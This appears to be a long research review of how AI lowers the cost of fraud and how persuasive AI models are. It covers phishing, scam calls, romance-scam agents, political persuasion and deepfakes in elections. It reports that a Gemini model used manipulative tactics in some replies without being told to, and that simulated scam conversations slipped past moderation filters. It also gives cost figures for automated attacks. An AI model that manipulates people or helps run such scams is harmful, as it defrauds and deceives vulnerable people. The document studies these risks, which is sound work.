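Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research developed much of the economics of online crime before the current AI models existed. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), they argue that most internet users escape harm each year, even though many ignore basic security advice, because an attack on a large population has to pay on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

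At a success rate of 0.5 per cent and a gain of $3,000, a fraud attempt brings in $15 on average. If each attempt costs $20 of the swindler's time, he loses $5 per attempt. If a chatbot reduces the cost to $0.50, he makes $14.50. All 80 million attempts would bring in $1.2 billion. They would cost $1.6 billion at $20 each, but only $40 million at $0.50 each.

Herley gives a general condition for when it pays to attack everyone in a population:

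d > C / (G + C)

Here d is the share of people who would yield a profit, C is the cost of an attempt, and G is the net gain from a successful one. If an attempt costs $20 and a success brings in $3,000, G is $2,980, and at least one in 150 people (0.67 per cent) must fall for the scam for it to break even. If an attempt costs $0.50, one in 6,000 is enough.

Cheap attempts also make it profitable to defraud poorer people. If 0.5 per cent of attempts succeed, a scammer who spends $20 on each attempt profits only if each victim loses more than $4,000. At $0.50 per attempt, that threshold falls to $100.

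Lower costs also reduce the risk for a beginner. Herley describes an attacker who pays $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries on average. After 1,000 attempts he has spent $20,000 and still has a 37 per cent chance of having found no victim. At $0.50 per attempt, those 1,000 attempts would cost $500, so people with little money could afford to try.

However, the number of attempts can grow much faster than the harm. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 people, 1,000 each have a 2 per cent chance of falling for a scam and the other 99,000 have a 0.1 per cent chance. If a swindler can tell the groups apart and each attempt costs him $20, he approaches only the first group, where an attempt earns $60 on average, and defrauds about 20 people. If an attempt costs $0.50, it pays to approach everyone, and he defrauds about 119. Attempts rise a hundredfold, but victims only about sixfold.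 The average success rate falls from 2 per cent to about 0.12 per cent even though more people are harmed, so a falling success rate does not prove that the harm is shrinking.

Herley uses the same reasoning to explain why so many scammers tell absurd stories about Nigerian millions. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but the correspondence that follows takes hours, so it helps to tell a story that puts off people who would later become suspicious. A scammer with a chatbot has less need to screen people this way. He can tell a more believable story and let the model talk to thousands of people who will probably drop out.

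### What an attempt costs with AI

Generating one personalised phishing email costs between $0.002 and $0.004, according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026). *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) puts the cost at about four cents when a model also researches the target online. At that price, researching a million people would cost about $40,000, which a swindler could recover from fourteen victims who lost $3,000 each. Researchers in Herley and Florêncio's field had treated researching individual targets as prohibitively expensive. It still works only if personal details, such as the name of the target's dog, are public.

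The 2024 experiment also compared the profits from human and automated phishing. People clicked on the links in both kinds of email about equally often, but a human expert needed about half an hour per email, while the researchers allowed one minute for the automated version. They assumed that 2.35 per cent of clicks would lead to a payment and that each payment would bring in $136. On these assumptions, the expert would earn about $31 an hour less than the average American wage, while the user of the automated tool would earn about $66 an hour more because each email took less time.

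These profits depend heavily on the assumed payment rate, which the researchers took from ordinary marketing because they found no credible figure for fraud. They estimated that the tool would take about $16,000 worth of work to build. At Russian wages, a criminal would need about 10,000 targets to recover this, but about 54,000 if only 0.6 per cent of clicks led to a payment. The researchers also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, and warned that large profits might last only until people and companies adapted.

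AI may also raise the loss per success. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that criminals have had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying a few valuable targets. Ransomware, for instance, locks everyone's files and demands payment because searching each victim's files for something more valuable would take too long, but a language model can do that reading. In emails from the energy company Enron, a model found without human help that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Searching the half-million messages for passwords and card numbers cost roughly $60 to $100, or less than a dollar for each of the 150 employees.

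Carlini and colleagues add that mistakes matter less in crime than in most other work. If a model reports a nonexistent weakness in 10 per cent of cases, the attacker loses about 10 per cent of his takings, whereas a hospital could not accept that error rate. They expected models to help state hackers only a little, because those hackers already have ample resources, and to help criminals who want money much more. But they were judging the models of early 2025, which were much worse at hacking than current ones.

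### What limits the volume

If the cost of an attempt were the only limit, fraud would grow until nearly everyone with $100 had become a target. The difficulty of moving the money helps prevent this. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) examines how thieves emptied American bank accounts with stolen passwords. Banks could reverse most online transfers, so the thief needed a "mule", an often unwitting accomplice who received the money and sent it on by a method banks could not reverse.

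In one example, a thief moves $100 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 as commission and forwards $90. When the victim complains, the bank restores the $100 and takes it back from the mule. The victim has lost nothing, the thief has gained $90, and the mule owes $90. Mules were hard to recruit and soon became useless, which may explain why stolen passwords sold for a small fraction of the money in the accounts. If mules are the bottleneck, an AI model that steals twice as many passwords may barely increase total losses.

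But this argument depends on the American rules for payments that customers did not authorise. In a romance or investment scam, the victim makes the payment himself and so does part of the mule's job. A persuasive chatbot could therefore help scammers get round a limit that held back password thieves. Scammers still need an account to receive the money, and they have to empty it before the bank freezes it, though a chatbot might also help them recruit mules.

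The cost of reaching victims is another limit. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets raises the cost only slightly. Unlike ordinary spam, a message that requires research on each person is not scalable. Doubling the number of targets doubles the cost of AI-written personal emails, but this hardly matters when each email costs a few cents.

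Large attacks are also easy to notice. In the 2024 phishing experiment, the researchers budgeted for a new internet domain after about every 100 emails, because spam filters block senders that appear too often. At that rate, 80 million emails would require about 800,000 domains. A criminal group could afford them at roughly $1 each, but it would struggle to register that many unnoticed.

Sending a huge volume of messages may also earn little money. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. The owners could send messages very cheaply but found few people who would pay. Herley also notes that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which lowers the return for each attacker. If ten gangs target the same widower, for example, they are competing for one set of savings.

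People also become more wary. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) estimates that a scam call by an AI voice would cost an attacker about $0.39, and that each successful call would cost from $0.50 with the least alert victims to $1.16 with the most alert. These figures cover running costs such as synthetic speech but not the work of turning a successful call into money. Wariness may therefore limit fraud more by making people check before they pay than by making calls expensive.

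### Why equal expected losses do not settle priority

A disaster that would cost $500 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $5 billion a year. Two million frauds of $3,000 cost $6 billion. Comparing only the averages would make the frauds seem slightly worse.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists four common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and the product of its probability and consequence. The last is useful for comparing very different dangers, but it obscures several things that matter when deciding which to address first.

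One consideration is whether society can recover. After a bad year of fraud, banks can change their payment rules and developers can improve their monitoring, so the next year may be better. In a pandemic or power grid collapse, most of the damage may happen before anyone can learn from it. Deaths are also irreversible in a way that thefts are not, even if the deaths are valued at $500 billion. This is the best reason to give such disasters priority even if their expected loss is somewhat lower.

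The fraud estimate is also easier to check than the disaster estimate. Banks and police can count some of the frauds, but the 1 per cent yearly chance of disaster is a judgement. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $500 million a year, and if it is 3 per cent, it rises to $15 billion. Ten years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent, because the probability of seeing no disaster in that time is about 99 per cent at the lower figure and still about 90 per cent at the higher one.

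This uncertainty is a reason not to neglect measurable harm because of a guess about a future disaster, but also not to dismiss the possibility of disaster because it has not happened yet.

It also matters who bears the loss. A loss of $6 billion a year, shared equally among 100 million households, would cost each one $60, which most would barely notice. Fraud instead takes $3,000 from each of two million households, and the poorest may fall into debt. Reimbursing the victims would spread the loss without reducing the amount stolen. The loss from a $500 billion disaster would be much harder to spread, because it could exhaust insurers and strain the government that had to help.

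### When harm grows faster than the count

In these calculations, every fraud is separate, so ten times as many frauds do ten times as much damage. Harm can grow faster than that if each act weakens something that other people rely on. A bank can keep making warning calls if 5 per cent of its customers stop answering them because they have heard about cloned voices. If 60 per cent stop answering, the bank may give up the calls, and the other 40 per cent lose the warnings too. The last few scams before that decision do far more harm than the first few.

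Kasirzadeh applies this idea to existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or declines beyond recovery. On the usual view, which she calls "decisive", the catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an AI system far more intelligent than people. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum" from his definition of catastrophe.

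Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions, including manipulation, disinformation and automated fraud, gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust. These systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the next. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

In this account, a catastrophe can still have a single trigger. An investigator who looked only at the final event might blame a disputed election or a bank failure and miss the years of damage that made it so dangerous. Ord's definition does not rule this out, because a definition cannot show what causes societies to collapse.

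Kasirzadeh explains how accumulating harms might become catastrophic, but she does not show that this is happening. She says that setting the critical threshold would require historical evidence, expert judgement and constant monitoring, and she leaves that task to other work. Without that threshold, nobody can tell whether two million frauds a year bring society much closer to collapse. Her list of contributing risks also includes surveillance, discrimination and job losses, so diffuse misuse might be only a small part of the cause. But she is concerned with existential catastrophe, and harms on the scale that company frameworks and state laws describe might require much less accumulation.

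The "liar's dividend" is a more specific way that fakes could harm people who never see them, by making true evidence easier to deny. The term, which *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) credits to Chesney and Citron, means the benefit that a politician or other public figure gains by falsely dismissing a true story as fake. If people know that anyone can fabricate a recording, a politician can deny a real one without having used AI.

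Schiff and colleagues tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. In some responses, the politicians questioned whether anyone could know what was true. In others, they blamed political opponents to rally supporters. When the scandal was reported in text, both kinds of response raised support for the politician, and did so more than silence or an apology. They were largely ineffective when the scandal was reported on video.

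The experiments give good evidence that the dividend exists, but they do not show that it grows with the number of fakes. The researchers varied the politician's response and the form of the report, but not how many fakes participants had already seen. Claiming that a story was fake worked at least as well as a plain denial, but not clearly better, so some of the benefit may come from denying the story at all. These claims also did not generally reduce trust in the media, which counts against the idea that every false denial reduces public trust. However, a single survey could easily miss damage that builds up over years, and video may become less persuasive as convincing fakes become more common.

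Doubt about one recording can have serious consequences. Schiff and colleagues describe a video that showed Gabon's president as healthy. They report that an allegation that it was a deepfake, meaning a fabricated or altered recording, helped to spur an unsuccessful military coup. The country's existing political tensions presumably contributed too, so the case is poor evidence that many small fakes alone can bring down an institution.

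### Adaptation, displacement and the size of a catastrophe

One reply to the accumulative argument is that people adapt before the damage becomes irreversible. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the liar's dividend. Banks can delay unusual payments, and families can agree on a password for emergency calls. AI can also help defenders. In the 2024 phishing experiment, a model identified about 97 per cent of the suspicious emails in a test set without flagging any legitimate ones, although the set contained only 18 legitimate emails.

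How people adapt to fraud affects how much trust is lost. Someone who hangs up and calls the bank's published number is safer and can still deal with the bank by phone. A person who stops believing any caller is also harder to defraud, but the bank can no longer call to warn him. General suspicion may therefore reduce fraud while increasing the loss of trust that Kasirzadeh worries about.

A second reply is that AI mostly displaces older methods. If every swindler replaced a written script with a chatbot, AI would play a part in all fraud even if the total stayed the same. Limits on moving money make displacement more likely. If the available money mules can move only $1 billion a year, a gang that uses AI to steal more passwords may just leave less for other gangs to steal. The reply is less convincing for scams in which victims send the money themselves. Displacement can also increase the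 harm if the new method reaches poorer victims or takes more from each one.

The third reply is that a harm can be large without being catastrophic. Six billion dollars is about 0.02 per cent of the yearly output of a $30 trillion economy, which can absorb such a loss every year and keep growing. The loss still matters, especially to the victims, but its size alone doesn't show that anything essential is at risk. Timing and targets matter more. If two million frauds struck the customers of one large bank in a single week, frightened depositors might withdraw their money and bring the bank down. The same frauds spread over a year and hundreds of banks would be much less likely to do that.

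## Experiments on AI persuasion and deception

The total harm from diffuse misuse depends partly on how often an attempt succeeds. To estimate this success rate, researchers have people talk to an AI model or read its messages. They usually compare these people with others who had a human partner, a different message or no message. The experiments cover political argument, manipulation, phishing emails and the slow building of trust in romance scams.

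### Political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these studies, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a fixed position, and rated it again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people who talked to the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to the model's position. The shift was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3. These were among the most advanced models in May 2025, but developers have since released much more capable ones.

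An average shift of 11.8 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that about one person in eight moved from complete disagreement to complete agreement. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

Opinions about a single policy may be easier to change than a choice between candidates, which voters often tie to a party. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, according to Fabio Giglietto's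 summary of the paper, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). The warning may have made some people more guarded. But participants had also agreed to listen to a political argument, which most voters never do.

A campaign considering using a model would also want to know how it compares with a good human persuader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers, several of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three experiments concerned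 British policy questions, and participants did not learn whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | About 13 |
| 43 elite debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
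| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research and five practice conversations | 8.3 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |

During coaching, debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points in the same experiment. The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average.

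In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence. Because participants were giving away real money, this is better evidence about behaviour than a rating scale, although people may be much more careful with their savings than with a £1 bonus.

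When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation with a model is therefore most useful to someone who needs a quick decision, such as a campaign in its last week or a scammer who asks for immediate payment.

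### What makes a model more persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, a model's size mattered less than its training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasiveness. But two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after its initial training.

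The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. The successful method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations produced no significant gain.

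That result matters for diffuse misuse because a developer cannot monitor an open-weight model on someone else's computer. However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service. A propagandist who copied the method exactly would still need that service, though he might be able to train a different reward model if he could collect enough conversations.

The model was most persuasive when the researchers told it to provide facts and evidence. This produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to a participant's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

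The 2026 study gives stronger evidence about the role of information, because Hackenburg and colleagues limited how much the models gave. The models normally wrote almost 300 words per reply within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

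Models in the 2025 study were only slightly more persuasive when they had personal information about the participant. The researchers gave them each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender and party. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than one point.

People who talked to GPT-4o changed their opinions 41 per cent more than people who read a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. Fixed articles on a fake news site are therefore less persuasive than a chatbot would be, though far more people may glance at an article than argue with a chatbot. Longer conversations do not explain the AI's lead over humans, because the restricted models kept people talking for almost as many turns as the unrestricted ones but were 4.2 points less persuasive.

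### The cost in accuracy

Models that made more claims also tended to make more false ones. Across the 2025 experiments, the researchers used another model to fact-check the claims and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts in its arguments, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

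Making false claims does not seem to make a model more persuasive. Telling the largest Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on candidates, told Science News that it was "not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to produce dozens of supporting facts may run out of true ones.

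But participants were poor at noticing errors. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A swindler who plans to disappear has much less reason to check his model's claims than an honest campaign, whose false claims journalists or opponents may expose.

### Manipulation with and without instructions

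A 13-point shift can come from good arguments as well as bad ones, so the political experiments do not isolate manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate manipulation from persuasion by good arguments. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason.

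Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two of the three groups talked to a model with a hidden goal, which was instructed to use manipulative tactics in one group and not to deceive people in the other. The third group read one-sided information cards, so the results show how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is less than the conversation's full effect.

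When instructed to manipulate, the model used at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in 30.3 per cent of its replies in the policy conversations. Without those instructions, it still did so in 8.8 per cent. An operator who only gives a model a goal may therefore get some manipulation without asking for it, which would also make it harder for a trust-and-safety team to recognise the operator's purpose.

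The model was most effective in finance, where it changed how people divided an imaginary sum between two funds and made them more willing to stake a small bonus on their choice. It was less effective on policy and least effective on health, where in one comparison the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards.

More manipulation did not reliably make the model more successful. In most comparisons, the two versions of the model had similar effects. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in participants' views, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used manipulative tactics more often with people who resisted it. Even so, a developer could not judge the danger by counting manipulative phrases.

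The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. A British experiment may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's effects elsewhere.

### Phishing emails

Fred Heiding and colleagues have tested AI phishing since GPT-4. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30 to 44 per cent of recipients clicked on links in emails that GPT-4 wrote. The rate was 69 to 79 per cent for emails that followed human-made rules for deception, and 19 to 28 per cent for ordinary phishing emails.

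A year later, automated emails had become as effective as human-written ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* randomly divided 101 people into four groups. The automated emails used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both 2024 models.

| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12 per cent |
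| By human experts | 54 per cent |
| By AI, fully automated | 54 per cent |
| By AI, with human help | 56 per cent |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54 per cent scored by both the human experts and the AI has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. Their lead over ordinary spam is large enough to be convincing, but their equal scores do not prove equal skill. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, whereas the AI researched each recipient. The experiment shows that cheap, individually written emails can match a good general one, but it did not test what an expert could do with the same research.

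Participants came mostly from universities and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails as part of the study, which may explain why more than half clicked. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a much lower rate among 108 older volunteers in California, who each received one to three AI-written emails. Twelve of them, or 11 per cent, clicked on at least one link.

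The older people and the students received different emails and were recruited differently, so the results do not show that older people are harder to fool. The volunteers knew they were taking part in a study on emails, which may have made them cautious. Nobody received human-written phishing emails for comparison, so the experiment also cannot show how many would have clicked on emails written without AI. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

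Personal details may matter more in phishing than in political argument, because they make a sender look genuine. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers judge emails that GPT-4o wrote using four levels of information about them. The lowest level included only the workplace, while the highest added the person's name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. The odds that someone said they would open the link rose by 28 per cent with each level, so they roughly doubled from the lowest to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1).

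Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, so the results reflect stated intentions, not real clicks. Their comments suggest a limit on automation. Accurate details made a message more believable, but wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion. A model that researches a million people will make some mistakes, and each mistake may warn the recipient.

### Scam calls and simulated romance scams

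Telephone scams also depend on whether a synthetic voice is convincing. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* reports that an AI scam call cost $0.39, while each success cost $0.50 with the least alert people and $1.16 with the most alert. These figures imply that about 78 per cent of calls succeeded with the least alert people, and about 34 per cent still succeeded with the most alert.

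Cloned-voice fraud needs a different test, because a parent has to mistake the copy for their own child. Asking strangers to tell real recordings from fake ones would show whether people can hear the difference when they are listening for it, but few victims are. A realistic experiment would have to play the copy to relatives over an ordinary phone line and cause some of the panic of an emergency, and frightening people that much would be hard to justify.

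Romance scams develop over weeks, so researchers can learn little about them from a single conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage over seven days. Each of 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, both presented as human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which made small typing errors, waited before answering and restarted the conversation after long silences.

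On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten of the 22 volunteers installed it for the AI (46 per cent) and four for the human (18 per cent). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, which one called "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

These results are striking, but they come from only 22 people, after another ten dropped out. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may just have preferred the productivity app. The employees were not experienced criminals. The experiment gives good evidence that a 2025 model could keep up a false friendship for a week, but weaker evidence that it would do so better than a practised scammer.

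The researchers also ran simulated romance-scam conversations through three filters: Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API. The filters flagged none of the conversations. The researchers suggest this is mainly because such conversations look harmless.

If agents can do this work, they could replace a great deal of labour. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that in one division of a scam company, with about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust. But insiders also said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model. The success rate in an experiment alone does not determine whether criminals will switch, because they also consider the cost of labour, the risk of police raids and the trouble of changing a profitable business.

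### From one conversation to an electorate

Suppose a campaign wants to change the outcome of a vote among 40 million people. The calculation below starts from the 12.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured among people they surveyed again. It assumes that an average shift of 12.9 points means 12.9 people in every hundred change sides, which is generous because many people shift their views without changing sides. The shares of people who see the invitation and accept it, and the effect of the opposing campaign, are invented for illustration. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

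| Assumption | People who have the conversation | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Every voter talks to the model | 40,000,000 | 5,160,000 |
| Only 10 per cent see the invitation | 4,000,000 | 516,000 |
| Of those, 5 per cent talk for long enough | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| The vote is five to ten months later, when the effect is 1.9 points | 200,000 | 3,800 |
| Opposing messages cancel half the effect | 200,000 | 1,900 |

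The final figure is less than 0.005 per cent of the electorate and would decide only an extremely close vote. A campaign could avoid most of the decay by talking to people just before they vote. If opposing messages still cancelled half the effect, about 12,900 people would then change sides.

Exposure and attention reduce the number most, from over five million to 25,800. In the 2026 experiments, the conversations on policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it would be hard to get people to talk for that long outside a survey, and that for mass persuasion the number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive each message is. Raising a model's persuasive effect from 9 points to 13 would increase the total by less than half, whereas getting 10 per cent of people to talk instead of 5 would double it.

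Opposing messages may offset more or less of a campaign's effect than the table allows for. If opposing campaigns use equally good models on the same voters, their effects might largely cancel out. But a covert campaign on a neglected local issue may meet no organised reply. Knowing that a message came from AI seems to offer little protection, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

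### What laboratory experiments cannot measure

The harm that AI causes also depends on what it replaces. If a campaign would otherwise have sent skilled people to talk to the same voters, the relevant effect is how much more persuasive the AI is than those people. In the follow-up, that difference was 5.6 points immediately after the conversation and 1.5 points months later. If nobody would have talked to those voters, the AI's whole effect counts. An experiment can measure both effects, but only observation of real campaigns can show which one applies.

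Researchers also cannot steal from participants, so phishing experiments stop at a click and the romance-scam experiment stopped at an app. Researchers can only guess how many people would go on to lose money. The 2024 phishing study took its rate of payments per click, 2.35 per cent, from ordinary marketing. If 54 per cent of 1,000 recipients clicked, about 13 would pay at that rate, but only about three would pay if the rate were 0.6 per cent. The click rate in the experiment would be the same in both cases.

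Experiments may underestimate the danger to the most vulnerable people. Gressel and colleagues rightly screened out volunteers in severe distress, but the scammers they interviewed looked for people who were lonely and eager for connection. A low average success rate can hide a high rate in a small group, and the average matters little to scammers who can identify that group.

Testing 76,977 people in separate conversations gives a precise estimate of the effect on an individual, but it does not show whether many small deceptions damage something people share, such as a town's trust in its bank after thousands of residents have received scam calls. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly addresses the manipulation of groups and societies. Researchers could not ethically expose a town to mass fraud, but they could randomise protection, for example by having banks introduce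 payment delays in some towns before others, and compare losses and trust over several years.

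## Observed use of AI in elections and influence operations

Researchers who study real elections have less control than those who test a model's effect on volunteers in experiments, but they can see how campaigns and foreign operators actually use AI. They collect fake videos, advertisements and covert accounts, and look for signs that voters noticed them. Between 2024 and 2026, they found a steep rise in AI use but little evidence that it changed an election result.

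### The elections of 2024

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 deepfakes that WIRED had collected from 2024 elections around the world, to check many commentators' prediction that deepfakes would disrupt those elections. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, one Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters.

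For each of 39 deceptive uses of AI in elections, researchers estimated the cost of making something similar by hiring an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. In the best-known case, a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and $1. A human impersonator could also have made it.

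The saving matters more to someone who wants many different fakes. A thousand would cost $300,000 at $300 each, compared with $1,000 at $1 each. But the 2024 cases were mostly single fakes. Fact-checkers also saw far more "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut video, than AI-generated content. In one collection from the American election, there were seven times as many.

Kapoor and Narayanan found the total of 78 surprisingly low and acknowledged that the database might have many gaps. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries. Both lists depend on someone noticing a fake and reporting it.

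Before the 2024 British general election, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the UK's Alan Turing Institute had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, TechInformed reported. CETaS found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably altered a result in places including the UK, the European Union, Taiwan and India. It saw much more viral AI disinformation in the American presidential campaign, though still a moderate amount, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

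In written evidence to the British Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute gave two reasons for AI's limited effect on elections. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with other falsehoods, such as false claims made by politicians and influencers. And people who watched deepfakes often already agreed with the message, so the fakes reinforced existing divisions without persuading undecided voters.

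A classified assessment by American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns but contained no evidence that any of them had successfully interfered in the 2024 election, Matishak (2026) reported in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*. The assessment covered only foreign governments.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

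The Alan Turing Institute's CETaS also followed the 2025 elections and described AI-enabled financial scams, attempts to lower turnout and more sophisticated disinformation. It added that some political parties made the problem worse. In 2026, parties and their allies became the most visible users of election deepfakes in the United States.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, looked for AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals in the advertisements it was already monitoring (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). It had found 33 by May 2026, 164 by early September and almost 300 by the last weekend before the 3 November vote. Sponsors spent at least $187 million promoting them, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting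 AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

The true total is probably higher, because the researchers can miss advertisements whose makers conceal their use of AI. Disclaimers became less common as the number of these advertisements grew. They appeared on 48 per cent of the advertisements in May, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and on 27 per cent by October, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

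Some of the advertisements showed invented events. In one realistic video, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughed at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Other advertisements mixed real and invented material. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, recited posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier, then added invented praise for them ("So true"). The words "AI generated" appeared in small type in a corner.

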